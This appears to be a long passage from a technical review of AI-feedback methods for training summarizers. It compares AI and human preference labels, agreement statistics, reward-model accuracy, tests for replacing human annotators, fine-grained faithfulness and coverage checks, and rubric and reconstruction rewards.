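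Developers still train summarizers in two steps. *SUMFORU* (2025), a system that summarizes product reviews for particular kinds of shoppers, first fine-tunes a model on a teacher's summaries. It then applies reinforcement learning with scores from Qwen3-235B, a large open model. The stated reason for the second step is that imitation does not guarantee summaries that fit each shopper's preferences. A useful check would be to have Qwen3-235B also write the summaries used for fine-tuning and measure how much reinforcement learning still adds.

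### A labeler with 125 million parameters

Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, used a much smaller labeler, OPT-125M, which has 125 million parameters, to train models 10 to 100 times larger. Unlike PaLM 2 XS, OPT-125M first learned the task from human labels, through DPO training on one part of a human preference dataset. Tao and Li then had it label the rest and trained each larger model twice on those pairs, once with OPT-125M's labels and once with the original human labels.

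On the Reddit summaries, the small model's labels gave better results than human labels for all four sizes of summarizer, from 1.3 billion to 13 billion parameters. The measure was the average score from a separate large reward model, which Tao and Li call the gold reward. No people compared the summaries, so the result shows only that the reward model gave higher scores to the summarizers trained on the small model's labels.

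Tao and Li's more detailed tests used dialogue data, where the small model's labels matched human labels on only 60.6% of pairs. When the two disagreed, the small model's choice had the higher gold reward 44.3% of the time. Tao and Li conclude that human labels also contain many errors, and that the small model errs mostly on close calls. It was also a better labeler than GPT-4, which was only prompted. Training on some human labels may therefore matter more than model size, at least for a narrow task.

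In their experiment, a model trained only on the pairs where the small labeler contradicted the human raters still improved its gold reward by 1.79 points, compared with 2.61 points for training on all the small labeler's choices. But both gains are measured from a model with no fine-tuning, and the procedure includes supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers before DPO. Much of the 1.79 points may therefore come from imitating reasonable answers, whichever of the two the labeler chose. Sharma and colleagues raise a similar concern about AI feedback in general.

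The study shows that a tiny model can extend a set of human labels to new pairs of summaries. It is weaker evidence that AI can replace human raters, because the model learned its preferences from those raters.

### Newer models

The Google comparison is still a standard citation for the claim that AI feedback can match human feedback on summarization. An April 2026 review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, cites it for this. The comparison's AI labeler dates from 2023. Current models are much stronger and would probably do at least as well on Reddit posts, but testing this would require training summarizers on both kinds of labels again and asking people to choose between their summaries.

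*Curriculum-RLAIF* (2025) applied conventional RLAIF to three newer models and reported summarization scores of 0.80 for Gemma-1-2B, 0.85 for LLaMA-3-8B and 0.90 for Qwen2.5-32B. Presenting the training pairs in a planned order raised the Gemma score to 0.88 and the Qwen score to 0.95. AI feedback therefore works with other model families, but the study compared methods of AI feedback only with one another, not with training on human labels.

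Other studies use models instead of people to judge the final summaries. In *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025), GPT-4 preferred the summaries of standard RLHF models to those of their SFT baselines 70.4% of the time for Pythia-2.8B and 68.4% for Llama-2-7B. These rates are close to the 73% that Google's raters gave RLHF. But when a small reward model judged the summaries, the rates were 65.8% and 63.6%. Changing the judge moved the result by almost five points, which is more than the gap between RLAIF and RLHF that a replication would have to measure.

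*SAW* (2026) uses Gemini 3 Flash to score summaries of Reddit posts, with the poster's own summary as a reference. A summary loses points if it omits a detail in the reference. Using a reference makes the scores more consistent, but it also makes the poster's choices the standard for coverage, even though Google's raters preferred model summaries to the posters' about four times out of five.

Human evaluation takes more work when the sources are longer. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) used GPT-4.1 instead of people to compare summaries of groups of news articles because extensive manual evaluation would have been too much work. GPT-4.1 preferred the summarizer trained with reinforcement learning to the SFT model in 64 of 100 votes when its summary came first and in 57 when it came second. The reinforcement learning model led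 in both orders, but position bias accounts for a large share of its lead when its summary came first.

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) uses the original OpenAI comparisons with a newer model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, but simulates the AI labels by reversing 40% of the human labels at random. Random errors tend to cancel out over many pairs, whereas a real labeler that overrates long summaries repeats that error, and the summarizer can learn it.

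*Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026) used automatic labels to train models to write long clinical summaries. An automatic system checked each summary's claims against the patient's records. The researchers then paired summaries that had similar coverage but differed sharply in how many claims the records supported, and trained on these pairs with DPO. The resulting summaries had less unsupported content and no fewer claims. Domain researchers who did not know which model had written each summary also found an improvement. This is good evidence that automatic labels can improve faithfulness on sources much harder than Reddit posts. However, the study compared the trained model only with the model before training, so it does not show whether clinicians' labels would have done better.

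## What does agreement between AI labels and human raters show?

Training two summarizers and asking people to compare them is a slow way to check an AI labeler. A quicker measure is its agreement with raters, the share of already judged pairs on which it picks the same summary as they did. Lee and colleagues calculate it like this:

agreement = (1/D) Σ 1[argmax_j P_ij = p_i], for i from 1 to D

D is the number of pairs, p_i is the summary the rater chose from pair i, and P_ij is the probability the AI label assigns to summary j of that pair. The bracket equals 1 when the rater chose the summary with the higher probability, and 0 otherwise. A soft label of [0.60, 0.40] therefore counts the same as one of [0.99, 0.01]. A labeler that guesses gets about 50%.

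PaLM 2 L agreed with human raters 78.0% of the time on the Reddit summaries. Lee's team compared this with human figures from Stiennon and colleagues, whose labelers picked the same summary as a researcher 77% of the time (±2 points), while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points). On these numbers, the model agrees with a rater about as well as another person would, but the comparison makes the model look better than it is.

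### The human figures include close calls

Lee's team measured agreement only on pairs where the rater was confident, meaning a mark of 1, 2, 8 or 9 on the nine-point scale. Stiennon's team left out only the pairs on which a labeler or researcher was indifferent, so its figures include close calls that the model's 78.0% excludes.

People would probably have agreed with one another more than 77% of the time on PaLM 2 L's easier pairs. The OpenAI team could, for example, set a confidence threshold for each labeler above which it expected the labels to match the researchers' choices 80% of the time. Lee's team used a different filter, so the exact rate of human agreement on PaLM 2 L's pairs is unknown.

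Agreement between people also depends on which summaries they compare. Two labelers agreed on 69% of pairs when the 1.3-billion-parameter SFT baseline had written both summaries, but on only 60% (±6 points) when the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model had written both. Good summaries of the same post probably differ less, which makes the choice harder. Agreement measured on pairs from a weaker summarizer may therefore overstate agreement on pairs from a better one.

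Agreement can fall below chance on misleading pairs. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 open models on LLMBar, a benchmark of paired answers (not summaries). In its adversarial part, the answer that looks better is the worse one. The models agreed with the human labels on 45.6% of these pairs, compared with a median of 89% on the benchmark's easy part. Always choosing the shorter answer would have scored 80%. A small classifier trained on the models' internal activations scored 85%, and still scored 69% after the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features. The activations therefore contained at least some of the information needed to choose correctly, but the models' answers did not reflect it.

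### What raises and lowers agreement

Agreement with the human raters rose with the size of the labeler, from 62.7% of pairs for PaLM 2 XS to 73.8% for PaLM 2 S and 78.0% for PaLM 2 L. Position bias probably explains part of the smallest model's lower agreement, because averaging its preferences over the two orders of the summaries leaves only a small difference to decide many of its labels.

The prompt mattered less, with one exception.

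| Prompt for PaLM 2 L | No examples | One example | Two examples | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 76.1% | 76.0% | 75.7% | – |
| Short, with rationale | 77.5% | – | – | – |
| Detailed | 77.4% | 76.2% | 76.3% | 69.8% |
| Detailed, with rationale | 78.0% | 77.4% | 76.8% | – |

Detailed definitions of quality and a written rationale each raised agreement by more than a percentage point, and together they raised it by 1.9. The team measured agreement on 3,000 to 4,000 pairs, which gives each figure a standard error of about 0.7 points. The smallest differences in the table could therefore easily be due to chance, but the fall to 69.8% with eight worked examples is far too large for that.

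This is surprising, because examples usually help a language model. Lee and colleagues tried ten different examples with the short prompt to check whether they had picked a bad one. The best example reached 76.1% agreement, the same as the prompt without an example. The researchers suggest that the model could already do the task and that the examples interfered.

The researchers also tried sampling 16 different rationales for each pair and averaging the resulting labels. Averaging should help if each rationale adds its own random error, but agreement fell to 76.2% with a little randomness in the sampling and to 72.8% with the most. Their best guess is that the sampled rationales were individually worse. In one example, about adopted kittens with a parasite, the first summary calls the parasite Giardia, a detail the researchers consider invented. The rationale sampled with the most randomness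 wrongly praises the second summary for including that detail.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

Suppose that one summary in every pair really is better. The rater picks the wrong one on a share a of the pairs, the labeler on a share b, and both on a share c. There are only two summaries, so when both are wrong they choose the same one and count as agreeing. They disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens on a share (a − c) + (b − c). Therefore

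agreement = 1 − a − b + 2c

If the two make their errors independently, c is a times b. A rater who is right 85% of the time and a labeler that is right 90% of the time are then both wrong on 1.5% of pairs, and they agree on 1 − 0.15 − 0.10 + 0.03, or 78%. But a labeler that is right only 85% of the time also reaches 78% if both are wrong on 4% of pairs, instead of the 2.25% that chance would produce. With the same rater, 78% agreement is compatible with a very wide range of labelers:

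| Pairs that both get wrong | Labeler's accuracy | Agreement with the rater |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93% | 78% |
| 1.5% | 90% | 78% |
| 4% | 85% | 78% |
| 15% | 63% | 78% |

The labeler in the last row repeats all of the rater's mistakes and adds many of its own. A perfect labeler would agree with this rater on only 85% of pairs, and a labeler can score higher only by repeating some of the rater's mistakes.

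A model can also agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Two raters who are each right 85% of the time, with independent errors, agree on 74.5% of pairs, so the labeler that is right 90% of the time agrees with each of them more often than that. On another benchmark, MT-Bench, Mukherjee and Sitaram's classifier agreed with the human labels on 75.6% of pairs, while people agreed with one another on 64.6%. Such a result could mean that the classifier judges better than the average person, or that it has learned the habits of the people who made the labels.

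The OpenAI figures do not fit well with the assumption that raters make independent errors. On pairs from the 1.3-billion-parameter baseline, labelers agreed with each other 69% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. If everyone's errors were independent, agreement between a labeler and a researcher would have to fall between those two figures, at about 71%, but it was 77%. The samples are small, but a plausible reason for the difference is that the researchers had trained the labelers to judge as they did and may have passed on their own mistakes.

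A similar puzzle appears with newer models. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 models judge about 50,000 pairs from 17 public sources, including the OpenAI summaries. On held-out pairs, the models agreed with the reference labels 66.5% of the time on average. That is well below 78.0%, but some of the models are very small, and some of the labels came from other models or from benchmark criteria. Across the full collection, the models agreed with one another 74% of the time. They may share mistakes, or the reference labels may contain many errors, and it is not possible to tell which from the agreement figures alone.

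Some of the disagreement may come from judges weighing coverage and accuracy differently, as the raters of the wedding-dress summaries did, rather than from mistakes. Cao and colleagues raised average agreement to 72.0% without changing any model, by fitting new weights to the models' separate judgments of qualities such as clarity and correctness.

### Better labels, a less accurate reward model

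Higher agreement ought to give a better reward model, and a better reward model ought to give a better summarizer. Lee and colleagues found that neither link is reliable. Their experiment with two prompts for PaLM 2 L, which the raters' preference for the detailed prompt's summarizer seemed to settle, looks odd once the reward models are included:

| | Short prompt | Detailed prompt with rationale |
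|---|---|---|
| Labels' agreement with raters | 76.1% | 78.0% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 77.9% | 74.2% |
| Raters' preference between the summarizers | 41% | 59% |

A reward model's accuracy here is the share of held-out pairs in which it scores the summary a rater chose above the other one. The labels that agreed more with human raters produced the less accurate reward model, but people preferred the summarizer trained with that model.

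Lee and colleagues conclude that a reward model's accuracy may be a poor guide to its usefulness. This could be because accuracy depends only on which summary gets the higher score, while reinforcement learning also uses the size of the difference. It could also be because the held-out pairs come from OpenAI's earlier models, while the reward model must score the new summarizer's output during training. But the experiment compared only two summarizers, and the team warns against drawing general conclusions from it.

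The other reward models also show only a weak link between accuracy and win rate. The one trained on human labels was 79.3% accurate, compared with 74.2% for the one trained on PaLM 2 L's labels and 66.4% for the one trained on PaLM 2 XS's. The first was 13 points more accurate than the last, but its summarizer's win rate over the baseline was only five points higher, or two after correction for length. The accuracy test also favors the reward model trained on human labels, because the same pool of people supplied both its training data and the choices it has to predict, so it can score well partly by learning their habits.

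Agreement with human raters can therefore rule out a clearly bad labeler, such as one at 55%. A difference of a point or two between labelers is weak evidence of which will train the better summarizer, and a more accurate reward model can produce a worse summarizer.

### How reliable are the human labels?

The OpenAI researchers ran one test where they had a fairly good idea of the right answer. They asked labelers to improve existing summaries with small edits, then asked other people to choose between the original and edited versions without knowing which was which. These raters chose the edited version about 85% of the time. If every edit was an improvement, the raters were wrong on about one pair in seven.

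Raters also erred more often when an edit shortened the summary. They chose the edited version 89% of the time when it was longer than the original, but only 76% of the time when it was shorter. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on human choices, chose the longer edits as often as people did but the shorter ones only about 65% of the time. Some of the shorter versions may have been worse, since cutting words often removes a detail. But if raters do favor length, sharing that bias will raise an AI labeler's agreement score.

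The researchers agreed with each other on 65% to 80% of pairs, depending on difficulty, but on about 95% of the pairs they had discussed. This suggests that many of their disagreements arose because one of them had missed something or read it differently, although discussion can also lead people to share a mistake.

Stiennon and colleagues found that discarding doubtful human labels generally made the reward model less accurate. Labels that raters gave with low confidence were less useful than confident ones but still worth including, and dropping the labelers who agreed least with the researchers did not help either. The confident pairs that Lee's team used to measure agreement are therefore only part of what a reward model learns from.

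Raters sometimes disagree with a reference standard because the standard is wrong. When the OpenAI team turned to news articles, its labelers preferred the first three sentences of an article to the dataset's reference summary. Because this looked like careless labeling, the researchers read the 20 cases, out of 143, in which labelers had preferred the opening sentences by the widest margin. In 13 of them the reference summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article. The agreement figure alone would have counted against the labelers. Finding out which side made the mistake requires reading a sample of the disagreements, which takes an afternoon.

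### A formal test for replacing raters

No agreement figure is obviously high enough to justify replacing human raters with a model. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a test for making that decision in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It compares the model with each rater in turn to see which of the two agrees better with the other raters, instead of checking whether the model agrees with the majority. The test needs at least three raters and between 50 and 100 items that they have all judged.

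For example, suppose the model chooses the broader summary in the wedding-dress pair, as four of the seven raters did. When the test sets aside a rater who chose the accurate summary, the other six split four to two in favor of the broader one. The model matches four of them and the rater matches two, so the model wins. When the test sets aside a rater who chose the broader summary, the model and that rater tie because they made the same choice. A tie counts in favor of both.

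Over all the items, ρ_f is the share on which the model does at least as well as the rater, and ρ_h is the share on which the rater does at least as well as the model. The test then checks whether the data rule out this hypothesis:

ρ_f ≤ ρ_h − ε

The constant ε is an allowance for the model's lower cost. Suppose that on 100 pairs the model wins 20, the rater wins 16 and they tie on 64. Then ρ_f is 0.84 and ρ_h is 0.80. With ε at 0.1, a t-test gives a p-value of about 0.01, so the model beats this rater. With ε at 0, the p-value is about 0.25 and the result is inconclusive. The choice of ε can decide the outcome, so a developer should fix it before looking at the data.

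The procedure repeats this for every rater and corrects for running several tests at once. The model passes if it beats at least half of the raters. Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and on nine of the datasets at least one model passed with at least one style of prompt. Adding examples to the prompt generally helped and asking for written reasoning generally did not, the reverse of what Lee's team found for summaries, so a prompt that works for one task may not work for another.

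This test doesn't work for many preference datasets because it requires the same people to judge every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human labels for each, replaces one of the three with the model's label, and measures how much their agreement changes. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the samples, disagreement rises by no more than a set proportion, 10% by default.

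The default margin is fairly generous. OpenAI's labelers disagreed with each other on 28% of pairs in the training data, so the margin allows disagreement within the trio to rise to 30.8%. One of the three pairings in the trio is between two people, so the model can disagree with each of them on about 32% of pairs. With enough data, a labeler that agreed with raters on a little over 68% of pairs would pass. PaLM 2 L might well pass, but its 78.0% agreement comes only from confident pairs, so it doesn't show whether the model would pass on all pairs. Most of the OpenAI comparisons also have just one label, so a developer would have to use those that several people judged.

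Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with the default prompt, and in 95 when each model used its best prompt. The outcome depended mainly on the task. About 100 items were often enough for a clear result.

They recommend the test only when alpha between human raters is at least 0.2. OpenAI's training labels have an alpha of about 0.44, if the two summaries in a pair win about equally often. For pairs written by the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model, where labelers agreed 60% of the time, alpha is about 0.21. As a summarizer improves, raters could therefore come to agree too little for the test to mean much.

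Both tests treat the judgments that raters share as correct. If raters all prefer longer summaries, or all overlook the same omission, a model that does the same will pass more easily than one that judges correctly.

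## Is it better to ask for separate judgments than for one preference?

A preference label records which summary won but not why. For example, the labels from the raters who split over the wedding-dress summaries give a summarizer no direct signal about whether to add detail or remove errors. Detailed instructions to an AI labeler do not change this. He and colleagues, like the Google team, define several standards in the labeler's prompt but take only one reward from its answer. A developer can instead ask about each quality separately, but must then decide how much each one counts.

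### Rewarding faithfulness alone

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, trained summarizers with a reward for faithfulness and nothing else. One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first should also accept the second. Large public datasets label pairs of texts for entailment, and the team used an existing classifier trained on one of them. The classifier reads the article and the summary and gives a probability that the article entails the summary. The reward for a whole summary is

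R(x, y) = (1 − α) log P(entailed | x, y) − α log[π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)]

The second term is the usual KL penalty, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Before weighting, the first term is about −0.1 for a summary with a 0.9 probability of entailment and −2.3 for one with a probability of 0.1.

The team tested this on XSum, a collection of BBC articles in which the opening sentence serves as the summary and the rest as the source. Opening sentences often contain facts missing from the rest of the article, so a model that imitates them learns to add unsupported details. Three raters judged each model's summaries of 100 articles and answered "no" to a question if they saw even a slight fault.

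| | SFT baseline | Stronger KL penalty (α = 0.2) | Weaker KL penalty (α = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported, according to the classifier | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| Supported, according to raters | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| Captures the important points (raters) | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| Concise (raters) | 35.0% | 45.3% | 61.0% |
| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |

A cheaper use of the same classifier, to remove unsupported examples before supervised training, raised the raters' figure only to 31.3%.

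The researchers had worried that a summarizer rewarded only for faithfulness would copy sentences from the article or leave out information. They found little copying, but the summaries lost detail. They examined 60 summaries whose entailment verdict changed during training, usually from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them, the model had dropped a detail such as a place, a time or a cause. For example, "arrested on suspicion of manslaughter" became "arrested". In another 13, it had replaced a specific detail with a broader description. The smallest model, with 220 million parameters, cut its summaries to half the length of the references.

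Surprisingly, raters thought the larger model's shorter summaries captured the important points better. XSum summaries are one sentence long, so many of the dropped details may have been minor or wrong. A summary of a long report contains many more important points that could be dropped.

The classifier also approved many summaries that the raters rejected. Of the 100 summaries from the model with the weaker penalty, a majority of raters judged 39 unsupported, and 28 of those contained a small addition such as a name, number or job title. One called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, which was true but not in the article. The classifier had accepted most of these additions, so the reward did not train the summarizer to stop making them.

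On the Reddit posts, the classifier labeled 99.4% of the entailment-trained model's summaries as supported, compared with 94.6% for OpenAI's RLHF model and 94.1% for the Google team's supervised model. This suggests that training on overall preferences does little to improve faithfulness. However, the same classifier had supplied the entailment-trained model's reward, the RLHF summaries were about 10 tokens longer and so had more chances to include an error, and no raters compared the summaries.

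### From one score to many small checks

Song and colleagues built FeedSum to find out what kind of AI judgment trains the best summarizer. They took 2,000 documents from each of seven collections (news, how-to articles, government reports, medical papers, everyday dialogue, interviews and meetings) and had 13 models summarize all 14,000, including three that were older and smaller than modern language models. They removed failures and documents too long for the labeler, then labeled the remaining summaries, about 125,000, in four ways with Meta's Llama 3 models.

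| Labels | Labeler | What it gives each summary | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak overall score | Llama3-8b | One score from 1 to 5 | 0.358 |
| Overall score | Llama3-70b | One score from 1 to 5 | 0.470 |
| Three scores | Llama3-70b | Scores from 1 to 5 for faithfulness, coverage and conciseness | 0.589 |
| Fine-grained checks | Llama3-70b | A verdict on each sentence and each key fact | 0.649 |

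The last column shows how similarly the labels and human annotators ranked summaries, where 1 is the same order and 0 is no relation.

The fine-grained checks use a method called FineSurE. A language model first splits the human-written reference summary into key facts. The labeler then checks each sentence of the new summary against the document for factual errors, and notes which key facts the summary includes and in which sentences. Three percentages follow:

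- Faithfulness is the share of the summary's sentences that have no factual error.
- Coverage, which the paper calls completeness, is the share of key facts that the summary includes.
- Conciseness is the share of the summary's sentences that contain at least one key fact.

One of the team's examples is a radio report with five key facts: Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, is visiting Washington; he is attending a memorial for the diplomat Richard Holbrooke; officials call the visit private; Pakistan is in political turmoil; and the United States is pressing Pakistan to curb terrorism.

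| | GPT-4 Turbo's summary | Mistral-7b's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences without factual errors | 3 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| Key facts included | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Sentences with a key fact | 3 of 3 | 2 of 4 |
| Faithfulness, coverage, conciseness | 100%, 60%, 100% | 25%, 60%, 50% |
| Average | 86.7% | 45% |

In each pair, the chosen summary must average at least 80%, and the rejected one must score at least 20 points lower. GPT-4 Turbo's summary is therefore chosen and Mistral's is rejected.

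Some of the verdicts behind these percentages are doubtful. The labeler is right that Mistral's summary invents an attack on the US embassy in Islamabad. But it also faults the summary for linking an attack to fears about extremists in the security services, which the report does too, and for a general warning about instability that the report arguably supports. It credits GPT-4 Turbo's summary with stating that Zardari is visiting Washington, which the summary never quite does. If all three doubtful verdicts were reversed, GPT-4 Turbo's summary would still have the higher average, 80% to 61.7%, but the gap would be too small for the pair to enter the training data. The source text also never describes the visit as private, so a faithful summary could not include that key fact.

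### Did the finer labels train a better summarizer?

The team trained Llama3-8b with DPO on 92,000 pairs from each kind of label. In the table below, the first number in each cell comes from Llama3-70b using FineSurE on 1,400 test documents. The second comes from three human annotators per task on 70 documents.

| Model | Faithfulness | Coverage | Conciseness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8b, no preference training | 0.864 / 0.902 | 0.583 / 0.636 | 0.450 / 0.784 | 0.632 / 0.774 |
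| Trained on weak overall scores | 0.836 / 0.868 | 0.594 / 0.669 | 0.453 / 0.826 | 0.628 / 0.787 |
| Trained on overall scores | 0.878 / 0.947 | 0.595 / 0.675 | 0.514 / 0.840 | 0.662 / 0.820 |
| Trained on three scores | 0.889 / 0.925 | 0.581 / 0.664 | 0.516 / 0.869 | 0.662 / 0.819 |
| Trained on fine-grained checks | 0.931 / 0.980 | 0.614 / 0.697 | 0.659 / 0.959 | 0.735 / 0.879 |
| Llama3-70b, no preference training | 0.931 / 0.953 | 0.596 / 0.659 | 0.487 / 0.792 | 0.671 / 0.801 |

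Labels from the weak model made the summaries less faithful. Training on the fine-grained checks produced the best summarizer, which the team released as SummLlama3-8B. It beat the untrained 70-billion-parameter model on average in both evaluations.

In the middle rows, asking for three scores instead of one brought the labels closer to human judgment but didn't produce a better summarizer, probably because of which summaries the labels rejected. The three older models wrote 74% of the rejected summaries under the single strong score and 81% under the three scores. From those pairs, Llama3-8b mostly learned not to write like a much older model, which it didn't do anyway. Under the fine-grained checks, the older models wrote only 31% of the rejected summaries, so many more of the pairs contrasted good and bad summaries by modern models.

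But the fine-grained labeler also had key facts that the others lacked. These came from summaries written by people, so they reflected human judgments about what matters in each document. Some of the improvement in coverage and conciseness may come from those judgments rather than from asking smaller questions. Giving the key facts to the labeler that produced one overall score could have separated the two effects. The faithfulness result is better evidence that smaller questions help, because the faithfulness check does not use key facts.

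The automated results are also circular, because the same model, using the same method, labeled the training pairs for the winning summarizer and graded its output. When the team replaced Llama3-70b with GPT-4o as the grader, the improvement in the average fell only from 0.103 to 0.092, but the improvement in faithfulness fell from 0.067 to 0.037. GPT-4o still used FineSurE and key facts from the reference summaries, so the swap tests the choice of model but not the method.

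The human evaluation is the strongest evidence that the improvement is real. The annotators used key facts that people had checked, and they found an even larger gain in faithfulness. But they followed the same scheme of checking sentences and matching key facts. Nobody asked them which summary they preferred, so the paper's description of the summaries as "human-preferred" goes beyond its evidence.

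The study also makes a small comparison with equally detailed human labels. About 1,000 human labels from UniSumEval raised Llama3-8b's automated average from 0.632 to 0.666, while 5,000 AI labels from FeedSum raised it to 0.702. The human set was much smaller, and the grader was again the model that had made the AI labels, so this doesn't show that AI labels are better. The average rose slowly as more AI labels were added, reaching 0.707 with 13,000 pairs and 0.735 with all 92,000.

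Song's team also tried the simpler method that Sharma and colleagues favor, fine-tuning on good examples. For each document, the team used the highest-scoring of the 13 summaries. The average for the three qualities was 0.672, well below DPO's 0.735, and coverage fell below its starting level. Preference training therefore worked better here than imitating the best summaries, at least according to the automated grader.

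### What one quality costs another

The team also used the fine-grained labels to train a summarizer on each quality alone.

| Quality rewarded | Faithfulness | Coverage | Conciseness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.864 | 0.583 | 0.450 | 0.632 |
| Faithfulness | 0.942 | 0.577 | 0.686 | 0.735 |
| Coverage | 0.846 | 0.640 | 0.438 | 0.641 |
| Conciseness | 0.877 | 0.493 | 0.892 | 0.754 |
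| Average of all three | 0.931 | 0.614 | 0.659 | 0.735 |

Training for faithfulness barely reduced coverage, which fits what Roit's raters found. Training for coverage slightly lowered faithfulness and conciseness, presumably because a summary that includes more is more likely to contain a mistake or something unimportant. Training for conciseness did the most harm, leaving summaries with fewer than half of the key facts.

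Yet the summarizer trained only for conciseness has the highest average in the table. Its large gain on one measure outweighs its loss on another, so weighting the measures equally would favor a summarizer that leaves out most of what matters. For the Zardari report, a one-sentence summary stating only that the United States is pressing Pakistan to curb terrorism would score 100% for faithfulness, 20% for coverage and 100% for conciseness. Its average would be 73%, compared with 45% for Mistral's summary.

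An average can also hide a loss of faithfulness. Song and colleagues tried KTO, a method related to DPO that learns from summaries marked individually as good or bad. Its average score was 0.730, almost the same as DPO's, but its faithfulness score was 0.809, worse than before any preference training.

Multiplying the scores penalizes a low score more than averaging them does. *Balancing Rewards in Text Summarization* (2025) trains a summarizer to increase hypervolume. For a single summary, hypervolume is the product of its scores if each scale starts at zero. The one-sentence summary above would get 1 × 0.2 × 1, or 0.20. A more balanced summary with scores of 0.75, 0.70 and 0.75 has the same average but a product of 0.39.

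*SAW* changes the weights during training instead. It gives more weight to whichever reward varies most, relative to its mean, in the latest batch of summaries. If quality scores average 8 with a standard deviation of 1.6, and conciseness scores average 9.5 with a standard deviation of 0.475, the ratios are 0.20 and 0.05, so quality gets 80% of the weight. The idea is that when nearly every summary scores well on conciseness, the remaining differences are mostly noise. On Reddit posts, this raised quality from 8.71 to 9.15 out of 10 and conciseness from 9.49 to 9.65, compared with equal weights. However, the same judge supplied both the rewards and these scores. The weights also don't reflect how much a reader cares about each trait.

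### Rubrics as rewards

Developers now often use separate judgments in the form of a rubric, a list of criteria that a model judge checks one at a time. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the general formula:

r(x, y) = Σ w_k · s(c_k, x, y), for k from 1 to K

Here c_k is one of K criteria, s is text y's score on it, and w_k is its weight. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses a version of this to train models that search for evidence and write research reports. A model judge scores each criterion from 0 to 4, and the reward is a weighted mean of those scores, combined with smaller rewards for format, citations and the use of search tools. If a report scores 4, 2 and 0 on criteria with weights of 3, 2 and 1, each score is divided by 4 and the rubric reward is (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0)/6, or 0.67.

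*DR Tulu* (2025), which also trains research models, argues that concrete criteria make the judge less prone to bias and its scores more consistent. FeedSum's results support this, since the vaguer scores favored modern models' summaries almost regardless of content. But a criterion such as "covers the main points" is hardly more concrete than an overall score, because someone still has to know what the main points are.

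That knowledge often comes from people, as FeedSum's key facts did. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model uses a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, and marks each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) derives its criteria from human preferences instead, so raters still influence the reward, though less directly than when they label every pair.

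Adding up points also discards information about which criteria a text met. With criteria worth 3, 2 and 1 points, a summary that meets only the first gets the same reward as one that meets only the other two. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) address this by adapting a statistical method used for exams. Their model estimates a text's quality from the whole pattern of criteria met and missed, and gives more weight to criteria that separate good answers from bad ones. On medical, scientific and general rubric benchmarks, the method scored a modest 1.7 points higher than a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They also point out that a longer rubric requires more calls to the judge.

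Some recent summarizers are trained with a mix of rewards from model judges and simpler measures, or without judges altogether. *Beyond Overlap Metrics* (2026) trains dialogue summarizers on a judge's score for stated principles, along with length and two measures of similarity to a reference summary. *MMLDSum-LLM* (2026), which summarizes long documents with images, uses only fixed rules for keywords, images, word overlap and length, to avoid "costly, unstable LLM-based reward models". Fixed rules always give the same summary the same score, but the word-overlap rule is ROUGE, which Stiennon's team had found unreliable.

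### Reconstructing the source

A reward can also test whether a summary is useful for a particular task. *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025) rewards a written summary of a learner's past answers if a second model can use it to predict other answers by the same learner. *SumOne* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out long tasks and build up histories too long to keep rereading.

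During training, the summarizer condenses an agent's older history. The system then hides about half of that history, in blocks of roughly 512 tokens, and a second model tries to reconstruct the hidden blocks from the summary and the remaining text. A model judge compares each reconstruction with the original and gives two scores: recall, the share of the original content that the reconstruction recovers, and precision, the share of the reconstruction that the original supports. The reward is

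R(S) = (1/n) Σ (recall_i + precision_i) − λ |S| / L_max, for i from 1 to n

where n is the number of hidden blocks, |S| is the summary's length, L_max is the maximum length allowed, and λ is 0.1. Suppose that two blocks have recall of 0.6 and 0.4 and precision of 0.9 and 0.7. The first term is then 1.3. If the summary uses half of the allowed length, the penalty is 0.05 and the reward is 1.25.

Zhang and colleagues also trained the same 2-billion-parameter model with a judge's direct score for each summary, keeping the data and length penalty the same. They then gave the summaries to an agent in place of its full history.

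| Summarizer | Web research (F1) | Software tasks solved | Questions about past chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Direct score from a judge | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Reconstruction reward | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

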